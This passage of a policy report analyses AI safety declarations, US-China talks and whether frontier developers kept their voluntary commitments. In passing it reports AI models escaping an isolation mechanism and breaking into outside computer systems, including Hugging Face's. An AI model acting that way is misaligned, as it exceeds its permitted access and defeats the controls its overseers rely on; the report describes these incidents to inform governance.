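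In Seoul six months later, companies promised more. Each would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level, and hold back a model if it couldn't. None of the later texts described here contains a stronger promise. But each company sets its own threshold, so a company could keep the promise by setting a high one.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The British government thought it was too vague about global governance and had too little on national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. Downs and colleagues would have expected the American government to return for a text that required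 almost nothing of it.

### What the United States and China want

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. American officials argue that central control would stifle a useful technology with bureaucracy, and that countries should govern AI through their own institutions. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

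The objection has some force. A UN regulator would give governments that censor the internet a say over American companies. The Soviet biological weapons programme also showed that a global rule without inspectors may restrain only the countries that mean to keep it. But the objection concerns who should make the rules, and it doesn't show that developers should be free to skip testing. Trump also has a competitive motive. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

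China wants the UN to be central to global AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to stay under human control and for testing based on levels of risk. It also called for developing countries to have an equal voice, and objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. In China, companies must register public chatbots with the authorities. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

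This position also suits China, because the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips and a norm against obstructing other countries' AI would help China catch up. But many developing countries share China's complaint, and their governments have little influence in the G7 or the OECD. Critics answer that China's domestic rules are largely about political content and that its government would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

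The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, comes closest to what China has asked for. Every member state can take part, along with companies and researchers. But the General Assembly set it up for discussion, limited it to non-military AI, and called for a summary from its chairs rather than a negotiated text, so governments take on no duty by attending. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the American think tank Brookings, describes that summer's meetings as evidence that the two countries were moving further apart.

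### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and invited other countries to join. It first listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the president of the European Commission. The number of countries rose to 21 a day later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) and eventually to 22. The United States and China did not join, and Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the first list.

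The signatories want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

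That institution would go far beyond anything in the earlier texts, but "explore" commits nobody to creating it. The word "mandatory" is also odd, because the signatories address the demand to companies and don't promise to pass laws requiring the tests. Most of the companies they have in mind are in the United States or China. The call resembles the early landmine campaign, in which governments with little stake in the weapon pressed those with a larger one, but it has no equivalent of Britain and France, which made mines and then gave them up.

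China's absence is harder to explain than that of the United States, since the call proposes human control and a role for the UN. China may not have wanted to join a mostly Western initiative, or the mention of verification may have deterred it.

### An alert channel between rivals

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. At their White House summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for these alerts. They also started a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

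Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

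Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear whether the separate exchange promised for November took place, or whether the leaders' conversation was meant to count as that exchange.

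A working channel would be useful in an emergency. Although they didn't trust each other, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 so that neither would mistake an accident for an attack. But a country would report only what it chose to, so the channel wouldn't help either side detect the other's secret progress. In models of repeated play, a lasting agreement needs that information. The channel also doesn't require either side to test anything.

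### Four layers of control

The White House Accord of 29 September calls for four layers of control at each signatory, as Mascellino describes. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

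The second, third and fourth layers resemble how banks supervise their own risks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks had separate teams for taking risks, monitoring them and auditing the monitors. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that this system had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because the people doing the checking had too little standing to overrule the people making money.

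The same problem could arise in AI. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them. But none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, so the directors would have to decide that themselves while competing with close rivals.

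Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that leading developers already had most of the internal controls and that these sometimes failed. In August OpenAI disclosed that a model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Accord is therefore most likely to change something through its outside auditors and board committees. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which auditors might eventually use to decide what to check.

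The signatories disagreed about what the Accord meant. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Both readings fit the text, which leaves open the possibility that the measures could one day become law.

### The Paris Call

France brought governments and companies together on 9 November, and they agreed to the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government lists nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies as signatories. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Bessent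 took part for the United States but didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

The most specific duty is that developers must have mechanisms to shut down models that they run, "including during training and internal use". This is more concrete than anything about control in the earlier texts, and it covers the period before release, when outsiders know least about a model. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it can't cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

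The developers promised less on testing. They will support evaluations by qualified outsiders "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy without changing anything it does. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The signatories set no shared limits on risk.

| Company | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
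|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | – |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | – |
| xAI | Signed | Signed | – |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Signed | – |
| Microsoft | Signed | – | Signed |
| Mistral | Signed | – | Signed |
| Zhipu AI (China) | Signed | – | – |

A company that didn't sign may not have refused, since the White House chose which companies to invite. But missing signatures still matter to rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI can't treat the Paris Call as an assurance about Google, their most direct competitor.

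### Bridgetown, Manchester and Dumfries House

Three more initiatives followed within a month. On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments and investors to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. These requests bear on safety too, because a country without its own chips or evaluators would have to rely on somebody else's tests to meet a duty to test. Guterres has little time to pursue the framework, because he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*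 (2026).

A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, calls the planned agreement the Manchester Compact and says it should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants leaders to approve it at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Compact has no signatories or agreed wording yet. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the Compact could reach the countries that the September call missed, but any of them could also weaken it.

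On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, published the ten Dumfries House Principles at a Buckingham Palace reception. King Charles had started the work in September by inviting AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans should always be in control, and developers should address "potential existential risks". The published summaries include no test that a company must run.

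Reports differ on whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI or only helped develop them. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that they signed, while The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they helped develop the text. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), supports the second account. It lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors and names no signatories. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles, which also falls short of signing them. The foundation adds that the principles aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

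Google DeepMind and Nvidia took part in a text that set no specific duties a few weeks after staying out of one that set some. The timing may be a coincidence, or it may have mattered who asked them, but companies would also act this way if they wanted the approval that comes with a norm while accepting as few obligations as possible.

### How far the idea has spread

The claim that humans should control AI has probably been through what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade, in which a norm spreads quickly once about a third of states (roughly 64) have adopted it. All 193 members of UNESCO accepted a version of the claim in 2021. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. Trump's Treasury secretary repeats the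 phrase about human judgment, and no major government argues in public that machines should be in charge.

But this wide agreement came easily because human control is still a principle, in Finnemore's sense. A general who approves each target an AI system proposes has kept control, and arguably so has one who only switches the system on. Nine countries have signed the Paris Call, whose shutdown mechanism is one attempt to specify developers' obligations.

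The duty to test for severe harm has made much less progress among governments. The 22 countries behind the September call are about 11 percent of UN members, short of a third, and do not include the two critical states. Counting each text as further progress would exaggerate support, because the same governments keep signing. Five of the nine countries on the Dutch list for the Paris Call were already on the first list for the September call.

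The duty to test has spread further among companies, since most leading American developers have promised some testing at least twice. But with so few companies involved, which ones are missing matters more than what share has signed. At most four of the twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments were Chinese, and the makers of the most widely used Chinese models did not join. The commitments haven't grown steadily stronger either. The 2026 texts add auditors, board committees and shutdown mechanisms, but they drop the explicit 2024 promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

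Neither half of the idea has been internalised. Leaders announced it four times in one autumn, which they wouldn't need to do if they took it for granted.

### Do more declarations help?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that norms get weaker when governments and companies keep issuing declarations that nobody enforces. In his view, people see that nothing happens to those who break a promise, so they take the next one less seriously. Panke and Petersohn's violation cascades work in much the same way.

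In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), Floridi described several ways companies can misuse ethical principles. In "ethics shopping", a company picks from the many available principles the ones that fit what it already does. In "ethics bluewashing", it makes superficial gestures to look more ethical than it is. In "ethics lobbying", it uses voluntary principles to delay or replace a law. Developers had many opportunities to do all three in the autumn of 2026. They could choose among the Accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles, and cite whichever they had joined as proof of their good intentions.

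Defenders of non-binding texts reply that binding ones usually need them first. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 had no legal force, but governments turned most of it into two treaties in 1966. In 1989 two UN agencies introduced a voluntary scheme under which exporters of dangerous chemicals sought the importing country's consent, and it became a treaty in 1998. The European Union based its legal definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's. Lawmakers in Europe and California later required safety frameworks like those the companies had promised in Seoul. Floridi himself sat on the expert group whose voluntary guidelines preceded the EU's AI law.

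Those examples are all voluntary texts that later became binding. But governments have reaffirmed the UN's eleven cyber norms for more than a decade without making them binding, and cyberattacks have continued. We therefore can't tell from the number of AI declarations whether they will lead to binding rules.

Floridi's objection applies best to texts that repeat an earlier promise in vaguer words, as the Dumfries House Principles largely do. It applies less well to the Accord's auditors or the Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms, because each adds something that outsiders could later look for and legislatures could copy. He would also need evidence that breaches of the earlier promises went unpunished and that companies then took the later promises less seriously. The companies' record since 2023 bears directly on this question, which the texts alone can't settle.

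## Have the leading AI developers kept their promises?

Leading AI developers have done much of what they have promised since 2023, but they have weakened the promise that could have hurt them most, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous. It is harder to say how much of their good behaviour the promises caused, because some companies behaved that way before they promised anything.

### The White House commitments

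In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and tell the public what the models can and can't do, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did.

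Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments didn't define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned each of 30 phrases from the text into a yes-or-no question. For the commitment to protect model weights, for example, they asked separately whether a company stores weights securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal them. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

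Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent in the published version of their paper. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% | 100% | 0% |
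| Share information about risks | 53% | 100% | 25% |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 71% | 14% |
| Research harms to society | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Palantir has full marks in one table in the longer version of the study, which would raise the average to 23 percent, but it is counted among the eleven in the text. The 92 percent for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that don't make audio or images got the points automatically. The eight that do averaged 84 percent.

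A score based on what companies publish can understate how well they kept their commitments. A company may guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, since describing its defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so they didn't break a promise by staying silent about the other seven.

The score can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable step, even if the company undercut it elsewhere. Meta earned the point on protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned full marks for testing its models by trying to make them misbehave, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington Post* report that the company rushed through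 its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most of them were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. For instance, several offered to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but not for finding ways to get around a model's safeguards.

The study also can't show whether the commitments had any effect. It covers only companies that signed and gives each a single score, so we can't tell whether they improved after signing or did better than companies that never signed. Part of the search for evidence went back to the beginning of 2023, so some of the evidence may be older than the promises. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway.

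The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap a selection effect.

### Grades in 2026

The newest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index uses grades from A to F and scores from 4.3 to 0. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

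| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

The three leaders' scores barely changed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because of a drop of only 0.03 points. Meta improved, while xAI and DeepSeek lost about half a point each. The July edition also added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, which may account for some of the changes.

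These grades measure how safe the reviewers think a company's practices are, not whether it kept its word. A company could keep every promise and still fail. The institute also isn't a neutral judge, since it campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence, and another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. That can't explain why Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral, but it is a reason to put little weight on small gaps between companies.

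### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because they required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Only four companies had published one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By the end of the Paris summit, about eleven of the twenty signatories had published a finished framework, and xAI had published a draft. Roughly half of these documents appeared in the last ten days.

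The total then stayed at twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight broken promises, apparently because it includes IBM and Samsung. Mistral and Zhipu still had no full framework in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

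The promise probably caused many companies to publish a framework. Nine of the twelve published their first after the Seoul text appeared, and the rush in early February makes sense only as a response to the summit, since no law required a framework then. But signing seems to have made no difference among Chinese companies. The three that signed published no framework, and neither did Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign.

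The frameworks don't constrain the companies very much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not matching what a competitor has already promised.

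A company could get low marks without breaking the Seoul promise, because the signatories never promised to match standards that aviation has had decades to develop. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. They also graded only the commitments written in the frameworks, so a company with good but unwritten practices would get low marks.

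The frameworks, however, fall short of the companies' promise to set risk thresholds that can be checked. Under the Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies were to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies have breached their thresholds.

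### Late and missing safety reports

Several disputes have concerned safety reports for particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a short safety report. Google said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

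Both explanations are excuses of the kind that Finnemore and Sikkink look for. Each company said that this model, or this release, didn't count as releasing a frontier model, and neither claimed that it could release a frontier model without a report.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report, although its framework promised to share test results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. It published one in August. Its draft framework from February had also set specific limits for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, which came out in August as well, no longer contained those limits. xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody, but a company that removes a limit after its model has passed it gives outsiders little reason to trust the next one.

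### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Three revisions attracted the most attention.

| Company and date | Old promise | New wording | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance that violates international norms | To use human oversight and due diligence so that its AI fits users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in AI, and companies that share their values should help support national security |
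| OpenAI, April 2025 | To release a model only if safeguards bring its risk down to "medium" or lower | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Its own safeguards achieve less once a rival's system has already raised the risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No promise to pause alone; regular public risk reports instead | If careful developers stop while others carry on, the world may become less safe |

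Google pledged in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, after employees and others protested against its work on Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The pledge was part of a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which Google removed from its principles in February 2025, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. The new principles include "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google explained the change in a blog post about democratic values and national security, which The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) quotes.

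The digital rights group EPIC called Google's change to its AI principles a broken promise. Its *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) notes that the old text listed things Google would not do, while the new text is vague enough to allow work on weapons. That reading of the text seems right. Google can still decline a weapons contract, but its principles no longer explicitly require it to.

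The old promise may have cost Google business. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also loosened their restrictions on military work between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Anthropic kept two limits. It refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Reporters later asked Amodei about the model's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because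 a human had made the final decision. A promise may therefore rule out very little, even when a company gives up a contract to keep it.

OpenAI said that before adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival, it would confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues found similar clauses at other companies. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets it weigh the extra risk of a model against what competitors have already released, and under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked them. Critics fear a race to the bottom. If every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival would slow this but not prevent it, because its minimum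 standard would still fall if the rival's did.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defends such clauses by arguing that fixed limits would put careful companies at a disadvantage. The game theory described earlier partly supports this argument. But the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous makes no exception for what rivals do.

Anthropic's revision is the most important of the three, because its 2023 policy was the first of its kind and other companies' frameworks followed its design. The Future of Life Institute calls the change a "walk-back" and wants Anthropic to reverse it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the institute's reviewers, says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the policies themselves, none of which states such a plan. Much like the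 countries that left the landmine treaty, Anthropic gave up its assurance that it would stop regardless of what its rivals did, before it had ever publicly had to stop training because of it.

Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic did so at length. Stelling and colleagues found smaller changes made without clear reasons. In August 2025 xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so. The next month Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That weakened the framework, but the same update also strengthened it by adding new risks, such as manipulation. Under the Seoul promise, a small change without reasons is a clearer breach of the duty to be open than Anthropic's large one, even though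 Anthropic's matters far more for safety.

### Does one small breach lead to another?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 offers one explanation of how that could happen. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in its boosters on earlier flights, but every safe landing made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the last launch, some of them warned that the seals could fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes the new rule.

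Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are gradually coming to treat departures from safe practice as normal. Competition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release. Each model that causes no disaster makes the next release seem safe, even if the next model is far more capable. Safety staff may learn things that never reach the people who decide. Companies also write their own frameworks, run most of the tests and judge the results, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the official safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. On this view, a company can have an accident even if everyone acts in good faith and follows its procedures.

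The argument, like the one-third rule, is based on cases chosen for their outcome. Barkett and colleagues accept that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

The late reports of 2025 fit the theory at first. Within four months, Google published a report three weeks late, OpenAI then skipped one, and xAI released its flagship model without one. None of them was penalized. But xAI published its report after people complained, and the main American developers published reports with their leading models later that year. Public criticism may have prompted them to do so, although California was also about to require such reports by law. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training to investigate when their models broke into outside computer systems in 2026, which they probably would not have done if they had come to see such incidents as normal.

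The promises to pause are a better example of Floridi's worry about unenforced declarations. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped them, and its reviewers complain of a "moving goalpost". None of the four faced a penalty. But senior people made these decisions deliberately, often with published reasons, which doesn't look much like the way engineers slowly got used to damaged seals. All four companies were also under the same competitive pressure, so each might have weakened or dropped its promise even if no other company had done so first.

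### What the promises can explain

Some practices that people credit to the promises began before them. OpenAI published a long safety report with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments, and had already let outsiders test the model for dangerous abilities. The commitments can't have caused either practice, though they may have helped both spread to other companies or survive when inconvenient.

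| Practice | What the promises may explain | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a first safety framework | Nine companies' frameworks, many of them timed for the Paris deadline | The EU was drafting rules; three leaders had frameworks already |
| Updating frameworks in 2026 | Little | Legal deadlines in Europe and American states |
| Safety reports with new models | Their spread to more companies | Customers want to know what a model can do; California now requires reports |
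| Testing by outsiders | Agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with US government testers in 2024 | Reputation; OpenAI used outside testers earlier |
| Paying outsiders to report flaws | Wider programmes that cover AI models | It is a cheap way to find faults before customers do |
| Marking AI-generated images | Some of the adoption since 2023 | An industry standard that dates from before the promise; fear of scandals over fake images |
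| Protecting model weights | Little that outsiders can see | Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets |

Outside testing has continued, and the Future of Life Institute praises OpenAI for the range of testers it works with. But the companies decide who gets access and when. In the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, no company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Companies could therefore cut back outside testing considerably without breaking a promise.

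The best evidence that a framework changed what a company did comes from two releases in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The protections included filters that use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had firm proof that its model was dangerous, and both faced close competition, so either could easily have released its model without the extra safeguards. Their frameworks required them to act before they had proof. Fear of a lawsuit or a scandal would also have encouraged caution, but it wouldn't explain why the companies acted at the point their frameworks had set.

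But about a week before the release, Anthropic slightly narrowed the security standard it had promised and was about to apply. The company no longer had to protect the model's weights against some employees who already had access to the systems that handle them.

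## Does one developer's restraint lead its rivals to follow?

Several frontier developers have loosened their promises because rivals might not keep similar ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls a race to the top, a leading company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers reward the company, and rivals copy the practice to avoid falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that rivals can use any safety techniques the leader publishes, and that detailed public reports on risk help outsiders judge every company.

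Amodei's main example is hiring. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices. When one of them accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

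This is Anthropic's account of itself, and Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies that changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whatever they think of them. A rival could then overestimate how much recruits care, which might still be good for safety, at least until the rival's recruiters noticed. Recruits can also more easily see whether a company has published a policy than whether the company follows it, so hiring probably rewards visible practices most.

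Amodei accepts that a race to the top works best for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the company would have less influence there.

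### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are probably the theory's best case, because Anthropic's two main rivals published their own within eight months of Anthropic's.

| Date | What happened | Possible outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic published the first framework | White House commitments in July; METR was promoting the idea |
| Late October 2023 | OpenAI said it was developing a similar policy | Britain had asked companies to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit |
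| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI published a first version | No deadline |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its framework | The Seoul summit began four days later |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised to have one | The British and South Korean governments organised the promise |

The three frameworks have the same basic design, which suggests imitation, as does OpenAI's decision to publish in December 2023 without a deadline. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and was recommending it across the industry, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have learned it from METR rather than from Anthropic.

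Government pressure accounts for most of the later spread of these frameworks, since most companies published their first one only after the Seoul summit. By 2026 some of that pressure was legal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, while the company uses its older framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Anthropic's example and the government pressure may also have worked together. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government listed "responsible capability scaling" among the practices it wanted companies to adopt, a phrase close to the name of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had shown that a company could write such a document and stay in business, which made it easier for governments to ask the others for one. However, it is much harder to get rivals to copy a practice that slows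 them down than to get them to publish a framework, which requires little of them.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

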